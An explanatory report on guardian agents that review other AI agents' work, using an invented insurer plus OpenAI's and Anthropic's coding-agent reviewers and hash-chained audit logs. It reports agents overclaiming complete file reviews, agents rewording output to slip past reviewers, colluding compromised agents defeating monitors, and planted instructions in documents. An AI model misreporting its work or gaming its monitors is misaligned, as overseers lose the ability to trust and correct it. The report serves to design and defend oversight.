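# Guardian agents that review other AI agents' output, and how outsiders can verify their work

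## What a guardian agent is and what outsiders want to know about it

A guardian agent is an AI system that supervises another AI system. An AI agent is software built around a language model that carries out a task with little human direction, in several steps such as looking up records, drafting text, filling in forms and sending messages. Companies that let such agents write to customers or handle money need to catch their mistakes, and one option is to have a second AI system inspect the work.

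For written output, a working agent produces a text, and a guardian agent, or reviewer, checks it against stated rules before it leaves the organisation. The organisation that runs both agents is the operator.

Take an invented insurer whose working agent writes 10,000 letters a month to customers. A customer reports water damage, and the working agent reads the claim and the policy and drafts a reply. The draft then goes to the reviewer, together with the policy and the customer's file. The reviewer applies a rule set, which is simply the written rules that the insurer has given it:

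- The letter promises no cover that the customer's policy lacks.
- Every figure in the letter matches the customer's file.
- The letter contains no personal data about a third person.
- The letter states the customer's right to complain.

The reviewer's verdict is its decision to release a letter, block it, rewrite it or pass it to a human. A release gate between the drafts and the post room lets a letter out only after a verdict to release it. For each verdict, the system also writes a decision record, a log entry that records the verdict and identifies the letter.

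### Filters, human approvers and later monitoring

Many working agents have some built-in protection. The insurer's engineers may have written a warning about promises of cover into the agent's instructions, or added a list of forbidden phrases to its code. These protections share the agent's weaknesses. A misleading email from a customer can confuse the agent and defeat the warning at the same time, and a developer who updates the agent may drop the phrase list by accident. Nadim Abdo, who runs identity and network access at Microsoft, made the general point in a blog post quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*: "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority." He wanted the controls outside the model, where it could not bypass or tamper with them.

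It is less clear how separate a guardian agent has to be. Deloitte's *Taking a first step*, which describes guardian agents that the consultancy tested in loan operations, allows for both guardians that developers embed in an application from the start and stand-alone ones added later. An embedded guardian can still do its job as long as the working agent cannot alter or skip it.

A human approver, like the reviewer, checks the draft before it reaches the customer. The usual argument against relying on people is that there are too few of them. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, a web page from the advisory firm behind the term, predicts that there will soon be too much AI for a company's staff to oversee. For the insurer, the main issue is cost. At three minutes a letter, 10,000 letters take 500 hours a month, the work of three or four people. Unlike software, an employee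 can explain a decision to a regulator and answer for it. Guardian agents need not replace people altogether, and Deloitte describes guardians that escalate cases to humans where the use is complex or ambiguous.

Monitoring after release checks letters that customers have already received. The insurer might have staff read 200 sent letters each month. That would reveal recurring errors, and the insurer could correct them and write to the people affected. But by then, a customer who was wrongly told that the insurer would pay for a new floor may have ordered it.

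### Gartner's term and its three types

IT Brew credits the term "guardian agent" to Gartner, a research and advisory firm that sells its analysis to heads of IT and security. The firm was using the term publicly by October 2024, when it predicted that 40% of chief information officers would demand guardian agents by 2028 (Gartner, 2024).

Gartner (2025) later gave a fuller definition in a June 2025 press release. It described guardian agents as technologies that help people with tasks such as content review and can also act on their own, including by redirecting or blocking another agent's actions. It named three types. Reviewers check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track what agents do so that a person or another AI system can follow up. Protectors adjust or block actions and permissions while the agents are running.

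These types overlap. In Computer Weekly's *Guardian agents*, Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer described a guardian that checks machine translations for accuracy and context before they reach the reader. It is a reviewer by the press release's wording, but Plummer called it a protector because it also applies guardrails before release. The insurer's guardian agent also does both, since it inspects text and can stop it from being sent.

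In February 2026 Gartner published *Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (Litan and Plummer, 2026). A Gartner market guide describes an early market without ranking the sellers. According to The Hacker News (2026), this one calls for features in three areas: a view of what each agent does, continuous evaluation of whether agents remain secure and compliant, and inspection and enforcement while agents run. Checking letters before release belongs to the third area, which covers outputs as well as actions. *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, a third party's notes on the guide, adds that a product that only monitors does not qualify as a guardian agent. If the notes are right, Gartner had tightened its definition since the press release, which listed monitors as a separate type of guardian agent.

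The guide described existing deployments as "mainly prototypes or pilots", although software companies already use AI reviewers on code that AI agents have written. It also called for controls on the guardian agents themselves.

Gartner's market forecasts need a warning because the firm sells advice on the subject; its June 2025 press release ends by pointing clients to a Gartner report and conference. That release forecast that guardian agents would make up 10 to 15% or more of the market for AI agents by 2030. Eight months later, the market guide projected a guardian agent market of more than $3 billion by 2030, which the third party's notes give as at least 6% of the whole. The notes attribute the $52.6 billion figure for the whole market to the research firm MarketsandMarkets. Six per cent of that is about $3.2 billion, so the figures are consistent, but the expected share is well below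 the 2025 forecast. IT Brew reports Gartner's estimate that companies spend less than 1% of their AI agent budgets on guardian agents, a share the firm expects to reach 5 to 7% by 2028.

Vendors help spread these numbers. Orchid Security contributed the article in The Hacker News, and AgilePoint offers free copies of the guide on its website. Both appear in the guide's list of vendors, according to the third party's notes. The forecasts are about how much companies will spend, so they are not evidence that a guardian agent catches mistakes.

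### Microsoft's Guardian Agents

Microsoft adopted the term on 19 October 2026, when it announced Guardian Agents as an addition to Project Perception, a security system it had introduced in July (The Indian Express, *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*). Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft's security business, said the reason was that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whoever makes them, because training rewards them for results and takes little account of an organisation's norms.

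Microsoft's guardians mainly monitor what an agent does and what it can reach. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes an expense-processing agent that opens an outside document with suspicious instructions hidden in it, then attempts something unrelated to its task. The system can then remove the agent's permission to approve expenses but still let it review them. If the risk rises further, the system can isolate or stop the agent. The Guardian Agents investigate why the risk changed and recommend or apply the restrictions. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) explains that humans set the security policies and the conditions for approval, because security staff cannot examine every alert once a company runs thousands or hundreds of thousands of agents.

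In Gartner's scheme these are monitors and protectors. They would be of limited use against a bad letter from the insurer. One of Microsoft's data controls might well catch a third person's data in an outgoing message, but the controls would probably miss a promise of cover that the policy doesn't include, because the working agent would have opened only files it was allowed to open and written only to the intended customer. The error would be in what the letter says, so a reviewer has to compare the letter with the policy to find it.

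Microsoft has a commercial interest here too. Infobae's *Lamentablemente, los modelos más avanzados no son confiables* (2026) points out that Microsoft invests in OpenAI and Anthropic while selling tools to supervise their models, and wants businesses to buy those tools instead of the model makers' own controls. Microsoft already has a large base to sell to. According to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026), the company counted more than 50 million agents on Agent 365, its agent management platform, at its Ignite conference in November 2026, where it also made Project Perception generally available.

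The Indian Express says the Guardian Agents can watch "every action of every agent", but this depends on Microsoft's software detecting those agents. The October announcement raised the number of types of local agent it can detect from 25 to 60, so "every agent" would have covered fewer types ten days earlier.

### What "every letter is checked" means

When a regulator asks for evidence that the letters go through review, the insurer makes the same kind of promise, that every letter is checked. Regulators, customers and auditors are outside parties, who must judge the operator's claims without running the system. The insurer controls the working agent, the reviewer, the release gate and the log, so unless the regulator can get evidence elsewhere, it sees only what the insurer chooses to show.

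The insurer's short sentence contains four claims: coverage, execution, performance and accuracy. Any one of them can be false while the other three hold.

Coverage is the claim that every output passes through the reviewer and that the outputs it blocks stay blocked. Suppose the insurer's print service has an old setting that posts any letter after 48 hours in the queue. In March the reviewer inspects all 10,000 letters and correctly blocks 150, but the print service posts each of those to the customer two days after it was blocked. The bad letters go out even though the right reviewer ran, made its checks and reached correct verdicts. Coverage also fails if one department sends letters to the post room without passing them through the reviewer. The other three claims can then be true only of the letters the reviewer received.

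The second claim, execution, is that the stated reviewer ran on this output with the stated rule set. The insurer has told the regulator which model it uses and provided test results for it. In July a contractor replaces that model with a smaller, cheaper one and tells nobody. The smaller model receives every letter, compares each one with the policy and the file, reports its checks truthfully and makes no more mistakes than its predecessor. But the regulator's test results now describe a system that the insurer has stopped using, so they would not show whether the smaller model did badly on next month's letters.

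A reviewer can also run exactly as stated and still skip part of the work. Performance is the claim that the reviewer made the checks it reports and based its verdict on them. In May the link to the insurer's customer database breaks, and the reviewer receives a blank page in place of each customer's file. It keeps reporting that the figures match. The working agent happens to copy every figure correctly that month, so all the reviewer's verdicts are right, but they would have been the same if the figures had been wrong.

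The last claim is accuracy, meaning that the verdicts are right. Two numbers measure it. The miss rate is the share of rule-breaking outputs that the reviewer lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it stops. No reviewer is likely to score zero on both, so the claim means little until the operator reports both rates.

Suppose the insurer has told the regulator that its reviewer misses fewer than 1% of rule-breaking letters. One policy covers sudden bursts of water but excludes slow leaks, and the working agent writes a letter promising to replace a floor rotted by a slow leak. The reviewer compares the letter with the right clause but wrongly treats the leak as sudden and releases the letter. If 200 of that month's letters break a rule and the reviewer releases 20 of them through similar errors, its miss rate is 10%. The month's log would still be complete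 and truthful, because all 10,000 letters passed through the stated reviewer, which made every check it reported, but 20 of the verdicts in the log would be wrong.

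## How a reviewer is built

Suppose a pipe bursts in a customer's kitchen, and the insurer's working agent drafts a letter offering £2,150 for a new floor. The letter gives the calculation as the £2,400 estimate less a £250 excess, which is the part of a claim that the customer pays. The customer's file lists the excess as £350, so the reviewer should stop the letter.

### From draft to verdict

The software around the reviewer first locks the draft so that the working agent can't change it during the review. It then collects the documents the reviewer needs, here the policy and the customer's file. It should use the claim number to fetch them from the insurer's own databases. If the working agent supplied them instead, and had opened the wrong customer's policy, the reviewer would receive that same policy and the letter would match it.

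Long documents are a problem because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time. In an early version of the reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the code change *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)* made the software shorten long entries and leave a visible marker wherever it cut something. The insurer needs at least markers like these, because if its software silently dropped the page of exclusions from a long policy, the reviewer could approve a promise that the page rules out.

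The operator normally puts the rule set in a language model's prompt, ahead of the letter. Anyone who edits that text can change the verdicts, so the operator has to control which version is in force. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this for its customer-facing agents. Staff edit a working copy of the rules, and the system enforces a separate, fixed snapshot. A new snapshot first runs in shadow mode, where the system uses it to judge a sample of live messages without affecting them. A human must approve every activation, and the system logs the rule version with each decision.

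The reviewer compares the letter with the documents and returns a verdict in a format that the release gate can read. The early Codex reviewer had to return a risk level, a risk score from 0 to 100, a rationale and a list of evidence, and the software approved anything that scored below 80. A single score would suit the insurer less well, because a £100 error in the excess might score only 20 and pass, even though it breaks the rule on figures. It would be better to ask for a pass or fail on each rule, with the sentence in the letter and the entry in the file that each result is based on.

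If the verdict is to release the letter, the gate sends exactly the text the reviewer saw. If the verdict is to block it, the gate holds the letter and can return the reviewer's reason to the working agent, which redrafts the letter with the correct excess and an offer of £2,050. The new draft needs another full review, because the agent may have made another mistake while correcting the first. If the verdict is to rewrite the letter, the reviewer makes the correction itself. If the reviewer can't settle the question, the letter goes to a member of staff with the reason attached.

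A review can also fail because the model's provider has an outage, the review runs past its time limit, or the model returns a rambling paragraph in which the gate can't find a verdict. The safe approach is for the gate to hold the letter unless it receives a readable verdict to release it. Engineers call this failing closed. A gate that fails open would post the letter unreviewed after a failed review.

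If the gate refuses letters on error, a three-hour outage during working time would hold up about 180 of them, because the insurer sends about 60 an hour. A manager with that many late letters may be tempted to switch the gate off. Staff need a procedure for these letters before the first outage, and one for very long letters too. Uber's system rejects any prompt above its length limit without running the model, which happens to 2.1% of its traffic. The same share of the insurer's letters would be 210 a month.

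### Ways to apply the rules

The simplest reviewer is ordinary code that searches for listed phrases or looks something up in a database. It gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run, and staff can read exactly what it checks. But it handles varied language poorly. For example, a list that includes "we will cover" misses "your new floor is on us".

Fixed code can still reduce how much a model has to review. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that lets Codex reach expected addresses and blocks unwanted ones, so only unfamiliar addresses need approval.

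A trained classifier learns to sort text from labelled examples. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, was an early classifier built on a language model. Meta trained a version of its Llama 2 model to label a user's message or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe, and to name the category of harm. Pal and colleagues point out that such classifiers typically apply the same harm categories everywhere. A polite letter that promises cover for a slow leak would fit none of them. The insurer could train a classifier on its own letters, but staff would have to label many examples and might have to do so again whenever the policy terms changed.

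A general language model prompted with the policy needs no such training. The insurer writes its rules in plain English, and a new rule takes effect with the next letter. The model can also handle wording nobody foresaw. However, it may give different verdicts on the same letter, and text inside the documents can change its verdict. For example, a customer's note in the file might include an instruction for any AI system to approve the claim.

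In GuardAgent, which Zhen Xiang and colleagues presented in 2024, the language model reads the safety rules and a description of the working agent, plans the checks, and writes a program that calls functions from a prepared toolbox. Running the program produces the verdict. This would suit a rule that no letter may offer more than the policy limit, since the program would look up the limit and compare it with the offer. The model can misread the rule and write the wrong check, but staff can read the code and run it again.

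ShieldAgent, a 2025 design by Zhaorun Chen, Mintong Kang and Bo Li, starts with the policy documents themselves. It extracts individual rules in a form that software can check and links them to the actions they govern. When the working agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the relevant rules and checks the action against them. The insurer could do the same with a long claims manual. But extraction could turn "we pay for water damage, except from slow leaks" into "we pay for water damage", and every later check of a water damage claim would apply the wrong rule. Someone in the claims department should therefore read the extracted rules before the reviewer uses them.

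GuardAgent and ShieldAgent review what agents do. For text answers, Pal and colleagues compared four methods at Uber, where the reviewer checks both the customer's request and the agent's final reply:

- The first method converts each message into numbers that represent its meaning and compares them with stored examples of allowed and forbidden messages. It was the fastest, but Pal and colleagues rated its performance low.
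- A classifier trained on examples from particular agents did well on those agents and worse on new ones, or when an agent's permitted tasks changed.
- A prompted language model rated high on performance and on handling new agents, and was the easiest to run.
- A combination of stored examples and a language model rated equally high but was harder to maintain.

Uber chose the prompted model. The people who built the system rated each method low, medium or high, so the ratings give only a rough comparison. Uber also wanted nine out of ten verdicts within a tenth of a second, which ruled out models it could reach only through another company's servers. The insurer can use a slower, more capable model because a letter can wait a minute.

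Pal and colleagues tested a related choice, between listing what an agent may do and listing what it may not. With only a list of forbidden things, the reviewer caught 14.5% of messages outside the agent's job. With a revised list of permitted things, it caught 93.5%. Using both lists roughly doubled the share of legitimate messages that it blocked. The test favoured the list of permitted things, because Pal and colleagues had used that list to label the test messages. Still, the insurer's first rule already relies on a list of what is permitted. The policy sets out the cover that a letter may promise, so nobody has to list every false promise in advance.

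### OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex

Codex writes and runs code on a developer's computer. It works inside a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and, by default, blocks network access. It must ask for approval to do anything outside the sandbox. These requests used to interrupt the developer, and some developers avoided them by switching the sandbox off or approving whole classes of commands in advance.

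*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a separate reviewer agent to answer the main agent's approval requests. It gives two reasons for the separation. OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which puts pressure on it to treat an approval request as an obstacle. A separate model call also makes the approval policy easier to test and improve on its own.

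The reviewer receives the proposed action and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands and their results. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing context but has read-only access, so it can't alter the files it is checking. The early version's prompt instructed the reviewer to treat the transcript and the proposed action as untrusted evidence and not to follow instructions in them.

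OpenAI publishes the default policy in Codex's open-source code. The policy covers actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, weakening security settings and destroying data. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer can approve low- and medium-risk actions when the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer must refuse critical-risk actions. A company can replace the part of the policy about its own environment, so an outsider who has read the default may not know which rules a given company applies.

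The reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 within the sandbox, without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The approval rate doesn't measure how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous.

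When the reviewer denies a request, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to reach the same result by a workaround. Codex may then try a safer alternative or ask the user. After three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, the software ends the agent's current turn. The user can override a denial, but only for that exact action and for one retry. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

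Auto-review blocks the action if the software can't assemble the prompt, the review session fails, or the answer is unreadable. The early version allowed 90 seconds and recorded a timeout as a denial with the maximum risk score of 100. The current version still blocks the action after a timeout but reports it separately, with a note to the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The insurer should also record timeouts separately from denials, so that letters delayed by slow servers aren't counted as dangerous.

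### Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and that over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, a model decides on these approvals instead of the user.

Most actions never reach the reviewer. Fixed rules let through tools that only read or search, and the agent may edit files within the user's project without review. Everything else, such as running commands, fetching web pages and changing files outside the project, goes to the reviewer, which is based on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

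This reviewer works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, without writing out any reasoning, and is told to err on the side of blocking. The action runs unless the model votes to block it, in which case the second stage gives the model the same material and asks it to reason carefully before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

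The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage blocked. It can overturn a block, but it can't catch what the first stage missed, and it sometimes clears a dangerous action that the first stage had caught. Anthropic accepts this in exchange for fewer interruptions and lower cost.

The rules are in a fixed template with three slots. Users list the systems they trust in the first slot. The second contains the actions to block, with more than twenty rules by default, and the third contains exceptions. The fixed text around the slots contains the model's instructions for judging an action's real effect and whether the user authorised it. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

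Like Codex, Claude Code receives the reason for a denial and can try something safer. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to stop and go back to asking a human for approval. If nobody is present, the software ends the process.

### From actions to letters

Auto-review and auto mode both review actions, but much of their design would also work for the insurer's letters. The reviewer can run separately, with read-only access and a written policy. It can also treat everything it reads as evidence and refuse on error.

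A cap on retries matters at least as much for text, because rewording a letter is easy. Suppose the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching a false promise, and the working agent keeps rewording the promise without removing it. If each review is independent, the chance that at least one of three versions gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. In practice the agent will often correct the mistake when it is told why the letter was rejected, but the insurer still shouldn't allow unlimited attempts.

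The coding reviewers mostly check whether the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. The letter reviewer needs more documents because it mainly checks whether statements are true, which has little to do with the customer's authorisation. Anthropic can hide the results of Claude Code's file reads and web fetches from its reviewer, because sending passwords to an outside address is wrong whatever the agent has just read, but the insurer's reviewer can't check a figure without the file.

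Reviewing code is closer to reviewing letters in this respect, since a change to one file may be wrong only because of what another file contains. OpenAI trained a model to review code. When the model could search the whole code base and run programs, it found more of the real faults, and more of its warnings were right. That is a reason to let the letter reviewer look things up for itself.

Both coding systems also do not review actions that they classify as routine. The insurer has promised to check every letter, so it could use a fast first stage to decide how closely to check each one, but not to exempt letters from review.

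### Where designs differ

A reviewer that uses the same model as the working agent is likely to share its mistakes. If the model misreads the clause on leaks while drafting, a second copy may misread it while reviewing, and a misleading note in the file could fool both. However, Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user intended, so a company that insists on a different model may end up with a weaker reviewer.

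Researchers in AI control, a field that plans for models working against their operators, often choose a weaker model as the reviewer because they have more reason to trust it. In *ORBIT*, a framework for testing attacks and defences in multi-agent systems, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) had the small GPT-5 Nano model watch a more capable GPT-5.4 agent that they had deliberately compromised. The insurer is mainly worried about unintentional misreadings, so it should first try a model from another maker, and keep it if it does as well on test letters as the working agent's own model.

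A reviewer that sees only the current letter can miss a problem that spans several. For example, a letter in May refusing to pay for a floor would look correct on its own, even if the insurer had told the customer in writing in March that the floor was covered. But a long history takes more computing power to read and offers more places to hide hostile text. Earlier approvals can also mislead the reviewer. In most of the missed actions that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly took something in the session, such as approval of a similar action, as consent.

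ORBIT includes both a monitor that judges each action by itself and a guardian agent that keeps track of what happened before. Hagag and colleagues report that these defences cut a compromised agent's attack success by 60 percentage points on a set of coding tasks. The same defences gave no measurable protection against agents that secretly worked together. The results cover the two designs jointly, so they give no reason to prefer either one. For most letters, the insurer could give the reviewer the current claim and any earlier letters about it, but not the rest of the customer's correspondence.

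**The working agent's justification.** An explanation can save the reviewer time. If the working agent writes that it treated the leak as sudden because the plumber's report describes a burst joint, the reviewer can check the report. But an explanation can also be persuasive and wrong. Anthropic's reviewer sees the commands that Claude Code writes but none of its other text, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approval. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse on a set of overeager actions when it also saw the agent's messages and the results of its commands. When Anthropic hid the user's messages as well as the agent's, the reviewer let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

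OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's visible messages. But a later change to the early version, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)*, limits what the reviewer receives when Codex retries an action. The software passes on the actual reason the sandbox or network stopped the first attempt, but not the agent's raw justification. The insurer could do something similar. Its working agent would give the clause number and file entry behind each promise, without any argument, and the reviewer would look up both and judge whether they support the promise.

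**Block or rewrite.** A reviewer can block a faulty letter or rewrite it. If a letter lacks only the paragraph about complaints, adding it is quicker than sending the letter back, but the reviewer then becomes one of the letter's authors, and nobody has checked the new text. Codex and Claude Code both return the reason and leave the correction to the working agent. This keeps the roles apart, though the agent may also learn from the reasons which wordings get through. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer. For the insurer, it makes sense to allow automatic rewriting only where the correct text is fixed in advance, and to put the rewritten letter through a full review.

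### A design for the insurer

Each of the insurer's four rules calls for a different mix of code and model.

| Rule | Code and database lookups | Language model | If the letter fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cover that the policy lacks | Fetch the policy that applied on the date of the damage | Find each promise and compare it with the policy and the claim notes | Return to the working agent, or to a claims handler if the clause or notes are unclear |
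| Figures match the file | Compare each amount and date with the customer's file | Identify what a figure refers to, if the letter is free text | Return with the correct figure |
| No personal data about a third person | Search for other customers' names, addresses and policy numbers | Look for descriptions of people that contain no listed detail | Block and pass to a human |
| States the right to complain | Compare the paragraph with the approved wording | None | Insert the approved paragraph and review again |

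The complaints rule is the easiest. The insurer's lawyers approve one paragraph, and the code checks that the letter contains it word for word.

If the insurer requires the working agent to fill in labelled fields, code can check the rule on figures with only a database lookup. The code reads the field for the excess, finds £250 in the letter and £350 in the file, and fails the letter. It can also redo the subtraction. If the letter is free text, code that only searches the file for each number could accept a wrong excess of £400 because the file mentions a £400 plumber's bill. A model would first have to identify the figure as the excess so that the code could compare it with the right entry.

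For personal data, a lookup can catch another customer's policy number, but a model is needed to catch a phrase like "your neighbour, who has been in hospital since the flood". The lookup will also block some good letters, because many customers share a name and some letters properly name a joint policyholder or the assessor who will visit. The insurer has to write those exceptions into the rule set, and Claude Code's template has a slot for similar exceptions.

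The rule on cover relies on the model more than the other rules do. For each promise, the model should quote the clause that supports it and the file entry that describes the damage. Simple code can then confirm that both quotations appear word for word in the documents, which catches invented ones. The code can't check whether the clause covers the damage.

All four checks should run even if one fails, so that the working agent gets every reason at once and doesn't use up its attempts fixing one mistake at a time. The insurer could allow two redrafts before a claims handler takes over. Some letters should go straight to the handler because redrafting can't supply a missing fact. If the policy covers sudden bursts but not slow leaks, and the claim notes record only that the floor was wet, someone has to ring the customer or the plumber to find out which it was.

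## What a monitoring log can show

If a customer complains in June about a letter the insurer posted in March, the insurer can show the regulator the decision record for that letter. How much the record proves depends on what the software stored in March and who could have changed it since.

### What a decision record holds

Ordinary software logs mostly record events such as logins, errors and changed files. According to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, agent logs also have to capture exchanges with the model, tool use and messages between agents. A reviewer's log should let someone reconstruct a single decision. The table shows a possible record for the first draft of the kitchen-floor letter, which had the wrong excess.

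| Field | Entry for the first draft | Use to an outside party |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the draft | Fingerprint of the exact text | Shows whether the posted letter is the text that the reviewer received |
| Rule set | Version 12, with a hash of its wording | Identifies the rules in force that day |
| Model | Maker, name and version | Identifies the model that the insurer says it used |
| Material shown | Hash and length of the policy, the customer's file and the whole prompt | Reveals a blank, missing or outdated document |
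| Result for each rule | Cover: pass. Figures: fail. Personal data: pass. Right to complain: pass | Allows a recheck of one result without the others |
| Verdict | Block, return to the working agent | Allows a comparison with what the release gate did |
| Time | 14 March, 10:02:11 | Shows whether the review came before release |
| Writer | Release gate software, version 4.1 | Shows who could have falsified the entry |
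| Case number | Shared by all drafts of this letter | Links the drafts to the letter that went out |

The hashes of the material would have exposed the blank customer files in May. All 10,000 records would have had the same file hash, which anyone who sorted the log by that column would have noticed. The hash of the rules changes whenever staff edit the rules, even if they forget to update the version number.

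*Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions on AI agents, uses a similar record. It stores the time, the action the agent requested, the exact versions of the permissions that applied, the outcome, and the result for each condition the software evaluated.

A missing field can make a question unanswerable. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy is that a person must approve each email with an attachment before it leaves the firm. For one such email, the agent's log has no approval and no identifier linking the email to other systems' records, and the firm has lost the approval server's log for that hour. An auditor can't conclude that the email broke the policy, because someone may have approved it. Zhao recommends that the auditor report the question as undecidable and name the record that would have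 settled it.

A hash can confirm that a text is unchanged, but nobody can recover the text from it. If the customer sends the regulator a photograph of the letter, the photograph's hash won't match anything in the log, so the insurer has to keep the letter as well. The letter contains personal data, which the insurer can't keep forever. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, encrypts sensitive text and erases it when the retention period ends. It keeps the rest of the row, so an auditor can still confirm that a decision took place and what the outcome was.

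### Who wrote the entry

Log entries made by the software around the reviewer are better evidence than the reviewer's own statements about what it did. The software might record that it fetched the customer's file at 10:02 and put it in the prompt, an entry produced by the fetch itself. The reviewer might then write, as part of its reasons, that it compared every figure with the file, but a language model could have written this without comparing anything.

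Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents misreport this kind of work. They gave twelve models tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs, and compared each agent's final report with the software's record of which files the agent had read. They counted a file as read if even one distinctive line of it reached the agent. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, although the files for each task fitted within every model's reading limit.

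In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. The insurer's reviewer has far fewer documents to read per letter, so its rates may be much lower. Smyth and colleagues also relied on a language model to classify the reports. But the agents' task is close to the reviewer's, which is to read documents and report what it found.

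Even an accurate report omits most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared 5,115 agent sessions with their logs and found that the agents' reports mentioned only 9.4% of the actions they had carried out. Much of this omission is ordinary brevity, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims.

The insurer should therefore have the fetching code record which documents went into the prompt, and store the reviewer's reasons in a separate, labelled field. The reasons can still help explain why a verdict went wrong. Human approvals also need a record separate from the agent's. In another part of Zhao's example, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the approval server held no approval for it. The chat entry doesn't establish that anyone gave the approval the policy required. If a claims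 handler at the insurer approves a doubtful letter, the staff login system should record the approval.

In *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI explains that traditional security logs show that a program started, a file changed or something tried to connect to the network, but security staff have to work out why. Codex's logs can also record the user's prompts, decisions on approval requests, the results of the agent's tools, and whether the network filter allowed each connection. When a security tool raises an alert about Codex, an AI triage agent at OpenAI reads these logs. Human security staff review its analysis to decide whether Codex behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or did something that needs escalating.

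OpenAI's staff use their own company's log to investigate an agent. A regulator reading the insurer's log also has to worry that the insurer may have edited it.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

In a hash chain, the software computes each record's hash from that record and the previous hash: hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ), where rₙ is the nth record and H is the hash function. *aiAuthZ* and *Mandato* both chain their records this way. *aiAuthZ* uses SHA-256, a standard hash function whose output is usually written as 64 characters.

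A toy hash function can illustrate the steps, using the log entries for letters 101 to 104. Each entry becomes the letter's number followed by 1 for release or 2 for block, so "Letter 102, block" becomes 1022. Adding the previous entry's hash to this number, multiplying the sum by 37 and keeping the last three digits gives the entry's hash. For the first entry, the previous hash counts as 0.

Letter 102 promised cover that the policy did not include. The reviewer blocked it, but the print service posted it anyway. To hide this, a manager changed entry 2 from "block" to "release", which changed the number 1022 to 1021.

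| Entry | Original calculation | Original hash | Calculation after the change | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: letter 101, release | (1011 + 0) × 37 = 37,407 | 407 | Unchanged | 407 |
| 2: letter 102, block | (1022 + 407) × 37 = 52,873 | 873 | (1021 + 407) × 37 = 52,836 | 836 |
| 3: letter 103, release | (1031 + 873) × 37 = 70,448 | 448 | (1031 + 836) × 37 = 69,079 | 079 |
| 4: letter 104, release | (1041 + 448) × 37 = 55,093 | 093 | (1041 + 79) × 37 = 41,440 | 440 |

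If the manager changes entry 2 but not its stored hash, an auditor who recalculates the hash gets 836 but finds 873 in the log. The change also makes every later stored hash wrong, so if the manager corrects entry 2's hash, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose stored hash was calculated from 873.

The manager holds the whole log and can recompute all the hashes in moments, even for a month of letters. The new log runs 407, 836, 079, 440. Every hash in it is correct, so an auditor who has seen no other version will find nothing wrong.

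Early work on secure logs mostly addressed a different threat. Schneier and Kelsey designed a method to stop an attacker who captures a machine from changing earlier log entries undetected. The insurer is a harder case because the party under suspicion has controlled the machine from the start. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which presents a design for agent records, points out that outsiders must still trust the operator if the operator runs its own append-only log.

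The remedy is to give someone else the latest hash. Suppose the insurer had sent 093 to the regulator on the evening it logged entry 4. The rewritten log ends in 440, so the regulator would know the log had changed. The toy hash has only a thousand possible values, so the manager could use trial and error to find a false log that also ended in 093. SHA-256 has so many possible outputs that nobody knows a practical way to do this.

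The regulator can't work out the contents of the letters from the hash, so lodging it discloses no customer data. The insurer could also send the hash to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the date. *Mandato* uses such a service for its periodic checkpoints.

A mismatch shows that someone changed the log, but not which entry they changed. If the insurer lodged a hash every hour, an auditor could narrow the search to about 60 letters. The insurer could still rewrite entries added since the last lodged hash without being detected, so shorter intervals would leave fewer entries open to change.

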